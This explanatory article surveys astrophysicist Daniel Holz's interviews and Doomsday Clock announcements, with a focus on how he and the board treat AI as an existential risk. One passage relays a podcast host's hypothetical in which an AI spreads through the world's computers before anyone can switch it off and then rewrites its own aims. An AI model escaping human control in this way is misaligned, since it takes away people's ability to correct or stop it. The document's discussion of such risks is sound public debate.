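# Daniel Holz's interviews and media appearances on existential risk and AI

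## Who Daniel Holz is and for whom he speaks

Daniel Holz is an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago who chairs the panel that sets the Doomsday Clock. The panel moves this symbolic clock closer to midnight when it thinks civilization is closer to destroying itself. Holz also founded and directs a university laboratory that studies existential risks, which are threats that could end civilization or humanity. Reporters interview him because of both roles, especially in January, when the panel announces the clock's new setting. They ask him about threats including nuclear war, climate change, engineered disease and artificial intelligence.

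Holz works on black holes, gravitational waves and cosmology, and he belonged to the team that in 2016 announced the first detection of gravitational waves. AI is outside his field, so he relies partly on what other experts tell the panel and partly on his own reading. A short newspaper quotation rarely shows whether an opinion is the panel's or his.

### Professor, chair and director

Holz earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago and was an associate professor there by March 2017, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet our new board members* (2017). The university now lists him as a professor in the departments of physics and of astronomy and astrophysics.

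The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit that Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of University of Chicago scientists founded in 1945. The Chicago scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime weapons program. They felt that they "could not remain aloof to the consequences of their work," a phrase the Bulletin repeats in *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023). The Bulletin introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947, with a design by the painter Martyl Langsdorf. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin describes itself as at its core a media organization, with a free website and a bimonthly magazine. It groups its concerns under nuclear risk, climate change and "disruptive technologies," which include AI.

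Holz chairs the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a group of experts formed in 2008, when a vote split the original 1945 board of directors into this board and a Governing Board. He joined in March 2017, when Robert Rosner and Lynn Eden were co-chairs. By December 2022 he was co-chair with Sharon Squassoni (Spinazze, 2022). The next month he helped unveil the Clock at a Washington news conference, and NPR Illinois (2023) ran a photograph of him there. He was chair by January 2024 (UChicago News, 2024) and still held the post in 2026. The chair automatically sits on the Governing Board as well.

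In early 2024 the board's expertise lay mostly outside AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* listed eighteen people, most of them specialists in nuclear weapons, climate or public health. No member's biography mentioned machine learning research. The member whose field came closest was Herbert Lin of Stanford, who studies cybersecurity policy. The board gained a little more AI expertise in June 2026, when Lin returned after leaving in 2025 and the board added Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear analyst who also serves on the Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board*, 2026).

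His third role, founding director of the university's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), is harder to date. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) dates the start of its summer research program to 2022. The program was first called the Chicago School of Existential Risk but had its present name by May 2023, the date of a grant in Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program* (2023). So Holz has directed XLab in some form since about 2022, when he was already on the Bulletin's board.

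Unlike the Bulletin, XLab belongs to the university, so when Holz speaks as director of XLab, he is not speaking for the people who set the Clock. The two organizations are easy to confuse because the Bulletin's offices and the Clock are in the university's public policy school. Holz has said that the Bulletin has no formal connection with the university and is not a research unit, and that this left him with nothing to offer students who wanted to work on these risks.

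### How the board sets the Clock

Holz gave the fullest account of the procedure in a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, a show about the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. The experts on the board work in separate groups, and each group writes a white paper on the dangers in its area. The members then meet, and each group presents what has happened over the last year, what worries it and what it is tracking. In recent years, Holz said, the biologists have reliably given the most terrifying presentation.

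After the presentations, the board considers its basic question of whether the past year made things better or worse across all the ways civilization could end. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, added a longer-term question when she spoke to CNN (2018), which was whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than over the whole life of the Clock. The board meets in June and November, and any change to the Clock follows in January. It also consults a Board of Sponsors, a group of eminent scientists that included 15 Nobel laureates in 2018 and, by the Bulletin's count, eight in January 2026.

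The members talk until they agree on one number. "There's no math involved," Holz told Shapira, and he would like there to be some. He has been working on what he calls a doomsday equation, with a term for each danger and further terms for how the dangers increase one another. He has found that even mild interactions between the risks change the result radically. So far the equation is his own project and plays no part in choosing the number.

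Because the board has no formula for setting the Clock, the seconds can show that its members think the danger has grown, but they can't be converted into percentage points. The board moved the Clock one second closer to midnight in 2025 and four seconds closer in 2026, so its members thought things had got worse both times, and presumably by more the second time. Readers can't work out how much of the movement came from AI, because the board publishes a single figure for all dangers and, by Holz's account, takes care not to present any one of them as its only worry.

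According to the Bulletin's FAQ, as reposted by Transcend, the board that sets the Clock studies past events and existing trends, such as the number and kinds of nuclear weapons or the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Holz told Shapira that the Clock is "not predictive" and that there is no probability distribution behind it.

Critics have called the Clock alarmist and inaccurate, as WBHM's *The Doomsday Clock has never been closer to metaphorical midnight* notes, and its setters reply that they are not trying to predict the future. That seems a fair answer to the charge of inaccuracy, but a weaker one to the charge of alarmism. The board announces each new record as the closest to midnight in the Clock's history, which compares judgments that different people made about different dangers over almost eighty years, without a fixed scale. Holz and his colleagues may well be right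 that the present is the most dangerous moment of that period, but the Clock shows only their judgment, and the evidence for it has to come from the white papers and the published statement.

It started at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 and stood furthest away, at seventeen minutes, in 1991. By 2020 the board was counting in seconds, and had put it at 100. The settings since Holz came to lead the board are these:

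- January 2023: 90 seconds, a move that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributed largely to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.
- January 2024: 90 seconds again.
- January 2025: 89 seconds, in a press release by Dombovari (2025), in *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight*.
- January 2026: 85 seconds, the nearest yet, as reported in UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

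### The board's message and his own view

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists among the board's responsibilities representing the organization to broadcast, print and other media "in coordination with the President and CEO." When a press release quotes Holz, the board's chair, the quotation is therefore best read as the board's agreed message. He may believe all of it, but he did not choose the subject or the emphasis alone, and the absence of some worry is not a sign that he does not share it.

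The January 2025 release shows how the Bulletin divides the work. Dombovari quotes Holz first, on the purpose of the Clock and the need for national leaders to talk. Four other members then cover one subject each: Manpreet Sethi on nuclear weapons, Lin on disruptive technologies, Robert Socolow on climate change and Suzet McKinney on biological threats. Lin discusses AI in weapons and in nuclear decisions. As chair, Holz speaks about all of these subjects, which leaves him little room in this format to discuss any one of them.

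News reports from the same days mostly repeat the same message. In the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Atomic scientists adjust 'Doomsday Clock' closer than ever to midnight* (2025), Holz explains the decision in the first person plural and names AI as one factor among several. UChicago News (2025) quotes him as saying that in moving the Clock closer to midnight "we send a stark signal." Such lines in several papers are one statement repeated. The pronoun is only a rough guide to whether he is speaking for the board or for himself. In Medill's *Doomsday Clock holds global disaster at 90 seconds to midnight*, a report on the 2024 setting, Holz first gives the board's reasons for leaving the Clock where it was, then says, using "I," that he cannot see how anyone could take the result as good news. The second remark is consistent with the first, and he is still speaking as chair.

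In longer interviews, the host can press Holz for his own opinion. When Shapira asked how much AI figured in his view of the risks, Holz answered that he could "channel" the Clock or give his personal way of thinking, and that "those are distinct." The probabilities of catastrophe he then gave are his own, since the board has never calculated any. He also explained that the public message is plainer than his private view because the board gets one number and little room for nuance, so it has to be clear.

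The difference between Holz's own views and the board's matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, on which they sound much alike. Shapira played him a clip from February 2024 in which Bronson, speaking for the Bulletin with Holz beside her, said "we're not yet convinced that it's existential." Holz did not disown the remark. He described the board's discussions as nuanced and pointed out that the field had moved since, but gave a personal estimate that few listeners would have guessed from Bronson's words.

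When Shapira pressed him on why the board's 2026 statement did not mention AI systems escaping their makers' control, Holz replied that such worries underlay its call for regulation, but added, "At least that's what I have in mind when I read this document." His reading carries some weight because he took part in the board's discussions as chair. But the whole board had to agree on the text, and other members may have had other things in mind.

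In features, podcasts and talks, Holz appears mainly as a teacher and as the head of XLab. Rivka Galchen wrote about him in The New Yorker in June 2024 because of "Are We Doomed?", the undergraduate course he teaches with the sociologist James Evans, which UChicago News has also described. Physics Today quotes him as XLab's founder. Two podcasts, the Lawfare interview with Kevin Frazier and the episode *Existential Risk* (2025), cover both the laboratory and the Clock. Writers tend to print all his titles whatever he is talking about, so the titles rarely show for whom he is speaking. The question he was asked is a better guide. He speaks for the board when he explains why it chose a Clock setting, and for himself when he says what he thinks will happen or what he would do. Sometimes he does both. The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, reported a public conversation in January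 2024 between Holz and the science educator Bill Nye about what people could do in light of the new setting, in which Holz was both following up the board's announcement and talking as a concerned scientist.

### The main appearances

Only the Shapira and Lawfare interviews have transcripts. The other appearances are either recordings or written pieces in which a journalist or press officer chose which of Holz's sentences to print.

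| Date | Outlet | Format | Speaking for | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Medill | News report | The board, with a remark of his own | Excerpts |
| January 2024 | Chicago Maroon | Report of a public conversation | The board and himself | Excerpts |
| June 2024 | Galchen, The New Yorker | Magazine feature | Himself | Excerpts |
| January 2025 | Dombovari, for the Bulletin | Press release | The board | Prepared quotation |
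| January 2025 | UChicago News | Report of the news conference | The board | Excerpts |
| January 2025 | Hawaii Tribune-Herald | News report | The board | Excerpts |
| July 2025 | *Existential Risk* | Podcast | Himself | Audio and one printed quotation |
| January 2026 | UChicago News | News report | The board | Excerpts |
| February 2026 | Shapira, *Doom Debates* | Long interview | Himself, and the board where he says so | Transcript |
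| June 2026 | Physics Today | Magazine feature | Himself, as head of XLab | Excerpts |
| – | Lawfare | Podcast interview | Himself, on XLab and the Clock | Transcript |
| – | UChicago News | Feature on his course | Himself, as a teacher | Excerpts |

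## What he told the press about AI

At the yearly Doomsday Clock announcements, Holz has mentioned AI as one danger among several, mostly for its effect on public information. In September 2026, when an interviewer asked him about AI by itself, he called it an extremely urgent threat. The difference is at least partly due to the setting. In January he has to cover everything that might end civilization, in a message the board has agreed on, whereas the September interview was about AI.

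### The announcements from 2022 to 2025

The earliest Doomsday Clock announcement known to include Holz was on January 20, 2022, when he was already a co-chair of the board. *At doom's doorstep* (2022), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, includes a photograph of him and fellow board member Suzet McKinney revealing the time, 100 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's list of dangers that day began with disinformation and ended with "disruptive technology" and the world's poor response to COVID-19. UChicago News quoted the other co-chair, Sharon Squassoni, in its story on the setting.

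The war in Ukraine dominated the next announcement, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed disruptive technology last among its other concerns in its 2023 press release. ChatGPT had been released less than two months earlier. That week Holz wrote an opinion article for CNN with Squassoni and Jerry Brown, the Bulletin's executive chair and a former governor of California. A Bulletin newsletter reposted by Salisbury CND (2023), a British anti-nuclear group, describes the article as an account of the threats behind the Clock's new setting, with some solutions.

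By January 2024 AI was in the headline of the Bulletin's release, again last in the list (Starkey, 2024). Other members, rather than Holz, spoke about it. According to the Chicago Maroon, Herbert Lin warned that AI could worsen disinformation and cause catastrophic errors in sensitive systems, and Asha George, a biodefense specialist, warned that it could help people with little expertise build a biological weapon. Holz talked with Bill Nye afterwards, but the newspaper printed only Nye's advice to vote from that conversation.

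Holz's first traceable remark on AI at a Doomsday Clock announcement came on January 28, 2025. In *2025 'Doomsday Clock'*, a report for ABC News (Hutchinson, 2025), he names nuclear risk, climate change and biological threats as reasons for the new setting, and then disruptive technologies such as AI. Advances in biotechnology, AI and space, he said, "have far outpaced policy, regulation and a thorough understanding of their consequences." He was criticizing governments as much as the three fields themselves.

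He also called misinformation, disinformation and conspiracy theories a "potent threat multiplier," meaning that they make the other dangers worse. AI is indirectly relevant to that argument because it makes falsehoods easier to produce and harder to detect. In the quotation he gave for Dombovari's press release the same day, Holz named no particular danger and said that the Clock exists "to start a global conversation."

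### The announcement of January 27, 2026

Holz said more about AI in 2026, though nuclear weapons still came first. The fullest account of his remarks by a large news organization is CBS News' *"Doomsday Clock" moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). He began by saying that the major countries had become more aggressive, adversarial and nationalistic over the year. He then discussed New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, which was about to expire, leaving "nothing preventing a runaway nuclear arms race." Next he cited record atmospheric carbon dioxide and sea levels, and said droughts, fires, floods and storms would keep getting worse.

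Holz called AI "a significant and accelerating disruptive technology" and said it was "supercharging" misinformation and disinformation and so making all the other threats harder to address. CBS News also paraphrased him as warning of an AI arms race with potentially dire consequences.

Holz may have meant an arms race between countries to build the most capable AI systems, or one to put AI into weapons. Levy (2026), in *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*, lists an arms race in AI infrastructure among the Bulletin's concerns, which suggests data centers and chips. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland, the board member who spoke on technology that day, said that the emphasis on technological competition was making it harder to cooperate on AI's risks, according to the Bulletin's release (Starkey, 2026). A race to build AI seems the likelier reading, but confirming it would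 require Holz's own sentence.

After discussing AI, Holz turned to politics. He said that if the world splits into rival camps, "it increases the likelihood that we all lose." He mentioned the fatal shootings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti by federal agents in Minnesota that month, and what he called an erosion of Americans' constitutional rights. His prepared quotation in Starkey's release was also mainly about politics. He listed "disruptive technologies like AI" third among four dangerous trends and called the accompanying rise of nationalistic autocracies a "frightening development."

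The university's own story, in UChicago News, begins its account of the board's reasons with New START, and its only quotation from Holz is the one about the runaway arms race. It mentions AI lower down, as a contributor to false information. The editors had a good reason for this choice, since the treaty had nine days left and nothing about AI had a deadline. But someone who read only that story could conclude that Holz, the board's chair, had said nothing about AI, when CBS News had reported two sentences and a warning from him on the subject.

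### The AI passages of the Clock statements

Holz's remarks in January introduce a longer statement that the whole board publishes. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists named three kinds of harm from AI. The American, Russian and Chinese armed forces are building it into their work, it could help someone design pathogens against which people have no effective defense, and it could expand disinformation campaigns. News agencies reported the same harms, as in KSL's *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever*.

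Neither the main statement nor its technology chapter, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), mentions misalignment or loss of control. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or switch off a powerful system. These dangers most worry the AI researchers who talk about extinction. The host of Doom Debates pressed Holz about the omission in February.

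The board came closest in a sentence about nuclear command. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might well be part of the systems advising that human. The board answered that even then "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems could present a serious danger." A black box is a system whose workings its users can't inspect. An officer with a few minutes to judge an apparent attack might be unable to check the system's advice and simply follow it, which would make the human decision a formality. That is a serious problem, but it comes from people trusting a tool too much, and it could happen even if the tool had no aims of its own.

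The previous year's statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025), covers much the same harms but differs in what the board wrote about AI as an existential threat.

| Subject | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Targeting in Ukraine and Gaza; possible role in nuclear decisions | Adoption by the US, Russia and China; nuclear command and control |
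| Disinformation | Falsehoods easier to spread and harder to detect | Larger campaigns; deepfakes |
| Biological misuse | Weapons for which no countermeasures exist | New pathogens with no effective defense |
| AI as an existential threat | "Highly speculative" on its own, but the dangers will grow | A "potential threat" in a list of apocalyptic dangers |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

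In *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that some respected experts feared an existential risk from AI, while others thought the idea speculative and a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. A year later the board itself called the idea "highly speculative", while conceding that each new generation of models would bring more danger. In 2026 it dropped that judgment and mentioned only a "significant public debate" about AI's risks.

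The board dropped an argument along with the phrase. In 2024 it had said that AI can do physical harm only if it is linked to something that changes the physical world. If someone connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, it wrote, "the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI." The 2025 version also counted human decisions as such a link. The argument isn't strong, because few causes of disaster act without some intermediate device, and a system that can persuade or deceive people already has the link that the 2025 version requires. The board lost nothing by removing a condition that rules out so little.

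It is unknown why the board left it out. Lin spoke for the board on technology in 2025 and Fetter did so in 2026, so a different member may have drafted the chapter. The members may also have no longer thought "speculative" was a safe word to print. Their requests to governments stayed close to the named harms. Two of the four actions at the end of the 2026 statement concern AI. One would reduce the chance that people use it to create biological threats, and the other would have the United States, Russia and China discuss guidelines for its military use, above all in nuclear command.

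### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

Eight months later, the mainstream press was covering the risk of human extinction from AI. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* included his caveat that the danger did not come from present models.

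Insiders had said such things before, but to a smaller audience. Fortune (2026) compared the more than 100 million views Coxon's post drew in a few days with the 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024.

Reporters now had a reason to ask Holz about AI alone. An American outlet published his remarks on September 25, which are known from a Chinese retelling two days later, 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026). The retelling does not name the outlet, and no American original has turned up, so we know the sense of what Holz said but not his English wording.

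Holz described AI as an extremely urgent threat. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, saying that AI, like atomic power in its day, is a new and extraordinarily powerful technology. When the interviewer mentioned that some researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at about 10%, Holz was glad that people were talking about it. He said the world could at last begin to discuss these risks, and he saw willingness to discuss them openly as a first step toward safety.

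Holz's welcoming of the discussion is consistent with his 2025 statement that the Doomsday Clock exists to start a conversation. He was not endorsing the 10% figure, and could have welcomed the discussion even if he thought the figure was much too high or much too low.

The headline calls AI the atomic bomb of this era, which goes further than Holz's remarks in the article. The writer also pointed out that governments built the bomb in secret while private companies are building AI, that physicists could predict how a bomb would behave while developers often can't explain a model's decisions, and that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. These points are reasonable, and Holz may agree with them, but the article does not attribute them to him.

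Hank Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at Holz's own University of Chicago, did not share the alarm. On September 14, in ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), he called the "cinematic version" of the danger very much overblown and said he didn't think AI by itself now posed a threat to humanity. He worried about software, because AI can write programs faster than humans can verify them, power grids and financial networks depend on reliable programs, and a malicious person with AI has a better chance of attacking them. He therefore saw some benefit in a slowdown, which would give researchers time to study these problems.

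Dan Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern University, was less enthusiastic about slowing AI development. He said a pause would delay other breakthroughs and that some existing laws already cover parts of the technology. He also said that most experts think a truly threatening artificial general intelligence is "many breakthroughs away."

Hoffmann disagrees with Hubinger less than the headline suggests. He was talking about current AI, while Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years and excludes present models, so both statements could be true. Linna's point about distance does conflict with the warnings, but it is weaker than Hoffmann's because Linna cited no survey of what most experts think, and breakthroughs had been arriving quickly. Axios described breathtaking leaps over the previous year in AI's autonomy, its skill at cyberattack and its ability to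 speed up AI research. In September Holz used the word "urgent," or a Chinese equivalent, which leaves open whether he expects the worst from today's systems or from later ones.

### Borrowed sentences

Holz's January quotations follow the board's text closely. In 2025 the precipice, the "stark signal" and the "potent threat multiplier" all came from the published statement, with small changes. In 2026 the phrases about supercharged disinformation and an "us-versus-them, zero-sum approach" came from that year's statement. The board opened its technology chapter in both years by stating that AI "continues to be a significant and disruptive technology," and Holz's best-known line on AI repeats this with "accelerating" added. As chair he may have helped to write these sentences, but they are poor evidence of how he reasons about AI without a prepared text. His 2025 remark that technology had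 outpaced policy has no close match in that year's statement, so it may be closer to his own words.

None of the quotations contains a probability, and the one question about a number, in September, drew an answer about the value of discussion.

Disagreement among the members is even harder to see from outside. A week after Holz's September remarks, Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current AI could bring on a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding them with information in a crisis. Holz could agree with all of this and still worry more than Lin does about systems that escape control, or the two may weigh the dangers alike. Holz was chair when the board called an existential threat from AI alone "highly speculative," and no reporter that week seems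 to have asked him whether he agreed.

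## The odds of catastrophe he gave in a long interview

Seven months before those September remarks, an interviewer had got numbers out of Holz. In February 2026, about a week after New START expired, he told Shapira that the chance of civilization ending from any cause, within roughly a century, was most likely 30 to 40%, and perhaps as high as 50%. He put the chance of people losing control of a superintelligent AI by 2050 at about 10 to 20%. (Superintelligent here means far more capable than any human.)

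Shapira argues for a pause in developing the most powerful AI and wanted to know why the board doesn't treat rogue AI as the most urgent danger, so he pressed Holz on AI far harder than a news reporter would. Holz pushed back at length on nuclear war and climate change, which makes it less likely that he agreed about AI only to be polite.

### Two estimates of different things

Shapira first asked for Holz's "P(doom)," his estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Holz defined doom as the end of civilization from any cause, within about a century or possibly longer. Some people might survive, but without electricity, cell phones or functioning governments. He then gave a spread of values that peaked somewhere between 20% and 99%. Anything under 20% would shock him, and he didn't believe 99%.

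Half an hour later, Shapira asked Holz for the chance of doom from an AI that becomes uncontrollable before anyone has made it care about what people want. Holz said he was "reasonably aligned" with the concern but gave no number. Shapira then put his own probability of losing control by 2050 at about 50%, guessed that Holz was at 1% or more, and asked where between the two Holz stood. Holz replied that 25 years leaves time for many generations of improvement, and that he would probably end up at 10 or 20%.

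| | All causes | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Civilization ends; some people may survive | People lose control of a superintelligent, misaligned AI |
| Time span | About a century, maybe longer | By 2050 |
| Estimate | Peak at 30–40%, perhaps up to 50% | About 10–20% |
| Uncertainty | Under 20% would shock him | Large; perhaps it "should be much higher" |
| Who set the terms | Holz | Shapira |

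Someone who has to pick a number between 1 and 50 will probably pick one well inside the range, so the question's wording may have affected Holz's answer, though he might have said the same without the range. He had defined the terms of the all-causes estimate himself and had been working on the problem, so that estimate is probably a better guide to his considered view.

The AI figure also got larger as it was retold. Holz asked Shapira for a full scenario, and Shapira described a company whose new system spreads through the world's computers before anyone has built a working off switch. He compared it to the Morris worm, a program that escaped its author's control in the 1980s and took down a large part of the internet. In his scenario, the AI might then rewrite itself, and nobody knows how to make sure the new version keeps the same aims. Holz agreed that all of this was a concern, but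 he was "more fuzzy" on what would happen after people lost control, and he would not say that everyone was then doomed.

A few minutes later Shapira restated the estimate as a chance of 10 to 20% or more of "extincting everybody." Holz was defending the Clock statement and didn't correct him. Shapira's mistake was partly understandable because he had first asked about doom, but Holz gave his number in answer to a second question, about losing control. Converting that number into a chance of extinction would require multiplying it by the chance that loss of control kills everyone, which Holz never estimated. If he put that chance at 50%, his figure for extinction by this route would be 5 to 10%.

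### The doomsday equation

Shapira also asked Holz to suppose that humanity had died out and to name the three most likely causes. Holz wouldn't rank them. He said nuclear war was the easiest to picture, because certain individuals can each order a launch and everything would be over within an hour. But he asked whether it would be a nuclear catastrophe or an AI one if an AI in the command system hallucinated something and launched the missiles. He left the question open, though the board had counted a very similar case as nuclear in its 2024 statement.

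He saw the same difficulty with climate change. Tens or hundreds of millions of refugees, and wars over water and farmland, could lead to a nuclear exchange. His answer was to ask how much more likely catastrophe is with climate change than in the same world without it. A single war can then be attributed to climate change, AI and nuclear weapons at once, so their shares of the blame may add up to more than 100%. This makes the risks harder to rank, but it is the right comparison for deciding what to prevent.

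Holz's doomsday equation would express this mathematically. Each danger is given a prior, an estimate that later evidence can revise, but "the interaction terms are critical," he told Shapira. He gave no figures, so the figures below are invented to show how interactions might work.

Suppose civilization faces three independent dangers over some period, each with a 5% chance of ending it. The chance of escaping all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, which leaves a total risk of about 14%. Now suppose that international cooperation has a 50% chance of breaking down, and that a breakdown would triple each danger to 15%. The total risk is 39% if cooperation breaks down and 14% if it holds. The overall risk is the average of the two, about 26%, which is nearly double the original figure even though no single danger exceeds 15%.

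The result depends on what the experts meant by 5%. In the example, it is the risk while cooperation holds. If 5% was instead their average over cooperation and breakdown, each danger would be 2.5% with cooperation and 7.5% without it, and the total would again be 14%. Interactions raise the total only if the separate estimates left them out. Holz seems to think they were left out, since he said that each danger taken individually gives a reasonable-sounding number. With biologists and nuclear experts preparing separate papers, he could easily be right. But whoever writes the equation would have to settle this for each term, or it would count the same danger twice.

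### Nuclear war at one percent a year

Holz and Shapira disagreed most sharply about nuclear weapons. Shapira said the world has a proven strategy of muddling through, with "a one percent chance or whatever" of failure each year, while a failure with superintelligent AI would be irreversible. Holz found 1% very optimistic. He thought the chance of surviving the Cold War had been 50% at best, and probably lower.

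His main evidence was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He said Kennedy and Khrushchev were both rational and determined not to end civilization over Cuba. They still came close several times through mistakes, miscommunication and ignorance of what forces were in the field, including nuclear torpedoes. He doesn't think the crisis would have ended safely with someone else in power or slightly worse luck.

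The two men's estimates were closer than they sounded. If the Cold War lasted 44 years, from 1947 to 1991, a risk of 1% a year gives a 64% chance of getting through it (0.99 multiplied by itself 44 times). An even chance implies a risk of about 1.6% a year. Even if Holz's real figure for survival were 40%, the yearly risk would be only about 2%. One Cold War is not enough evidence to tell these rates apart. Even 1% a year is a serious risk, since it adds up to about 21% by 2050. Shapira had put the chance of nuclear war killing half of humanity by then at around 20%.

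Their real disagreement was over whether the danger is tolerable and whether it is rising. Holz thought it was rising, because arms control was gone and nuclear testing might soon resume. He also pointed to the fighting between India and Pakistan and to Russia's war in Ukraine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the nuclear chapter of that year's Clock statement, lists both, along with the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, as conflicts in 2025 that risked escalation. Holz was also alarmed that so few people were worried, because complacent governments are more likely to stumble into a war. He had made the same point in a Lawfare podcast, *Daniel Holz on X-Risk and the Doomsday Clock* by Frazier, Holz and Patja (2024), where he called the nuclear risk perhaps greater than ever.

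One reason he gave drew on his background as a physicist. He said China's buildup has turned a two-sided arms race into a "three-body problem," and that three countries can't reach parity. That is true if each wants more weapons than the other two combined, which is how he described the American position, because even two countries can't both achieve that. But three countries can have equal arsenals if each is content to match its largest rival. So the instability he fears comes from what the governments want, and a third nuclear power makes it worse but not inevitable.

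Holz's figures don't fit together well. A 50% chance of catastrophe within a century, the top of his likeliest range, works out at about 0.7% a year from all causes. That is less than the 1% a year for nuclear war alone that he had called very optimistic. At 1.6% a year, the chance of nuclear war within a century would be close to 80%. He could reconcile the numbers by saying that civilization might survive a nuclear war or that the Cold War was unusually dangerous, but he talked as though civilization wouldn't survive, and he thinks the present is at least as dangerous as the Cold War. He probably gave both figures as rough impressions and never multiplied them out. If his view of the Cold War is right, his all-causes estimate is probably too low.

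### The complaint that the Clock neglects misalignment

Shapira complained that the board had never explicitly acknowledged the risk of misaligned AI. The clip he played of Bronson's "not yet convinced" remark almost certainly comes from a discussion with Bronson and Holz at the University of Chicago's International House on February 6, 2024, two weeks after the board left the Clock at 90 seconds. The newspaper columnist Neil Steinberg moderated the discussion and announced it on his blog, Every Goddamn Day, in *Sun might get us before atomic bombs do* (2024).

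Holz agreed with her that evening. The Chicago Maroon paraphrased him as saying that he did not see AI as a current existential threat because the true level of threat was highly uncertain. But he did describe misinformation and disinformation as existential, because they make it hard to know what is real. Neither he nor Shapira mentioned any of this in 2026. Holz said Bronson had been trying to convey the uncertainty, and that his own number would likely have been different five years earlier.

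His public position had moved within two years. By December 2024 he was telling Frazier and colleagues that mainstream scientists expected some of the worrisome aspects of AI within a few years, and that he was "very hesitant" to say it was not an urgent concern. The word "current" leaves some room for both positions, since a person can consistently think that AI is no existential threat today and has a 10 to 20% chance of escaping control by 2050. But by 2026, the same uncertainty that had kept him from calling AI existential in 2024 was his reason for refusing to rule out catastrophe. The later reasoning is better, because not knowing how dangerous something is doesn't entitle anyone to treat the risk as close to zero. Shapira objected to Bronson's "not yet convinced" on similar grounds, because a 10% chance of disaster calls for action long before anyone is convinced it will happen.

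Holz replied on behalf of the board, "We certainly discuss it." He said that misalignment was one of the reasons the board calls AI a growing concern, even if it isn't listed, and that the board would probably be more specific in later years. He also interpreted the board's call for guardrails as including alignment and the need for a kill switch.

The first part of this has good support. In a 2023 Q&A with the Columbia Journalism Review, the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, said that board members had discussed their differences over whether and how soon superintelligence will come. One member, Jon Wolfsthal, endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. When Shapira read the endorsement aloud, Holz agreed with it and called it consistent with the board's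 statement. Only Wolfsthal's second sentence, which asks governments to act, is consistent with that statement.

The guardrails are harder to find in the 2026 statement by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Bulletin criticized the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety, and in the technology chapter it called for "appropriate governance" of AI, though for the sake of reliable information. Such rules might also help people keep control of advanced systems. The Bulletin also complained that companies have little incentive to prioritize "guardrails and AI safety measures," but this was in the biology chapter, where the worry is that people will misuse AI to design viruses. None of the recommendations deals with a system that nobody can switch off. Shapira was right about the text, since only a reader who already fears misalignment would see where it fits.

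Holz's other defense was that the Clock is not meant to predict. Its treatment of mirror life counts against this defense. Mirror life would consist of synthetic cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, and it might spread unchecked because nothing in nature has evolved to consume it. No one has made a mirror cell, yet the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave the danger a full paragraph, called it potentially existential, and asked the world to prevent it. The board was responding to a public warning by scientists, but AI researchers had also issued a public warning about extinction in 2023. Mirror life may have been easier to agree on because the remedy is simply not to make it and the experts are less divided. That would explain the difference in treatment, but it is not the defense Holz gave.

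### Climate change and the hope of innovation

Toward the end, Holz returned to a remark of Shapira's that had bothered him. Shapira was content to put off dealing with climate change because adding sulfur dioxide to the atmosphere could cool the planet and give engineers perhaps fifty years to develop better tools. Holz accepted that sulfur has a cooling effect and that a cleaner version might offset some of the warming, but he doubted that it could do enough, and it would do nothing about acidification. When Shapira said that somebody would innovate a way out of California's water shortages, Holz asked, "why isn't that true for AI?"

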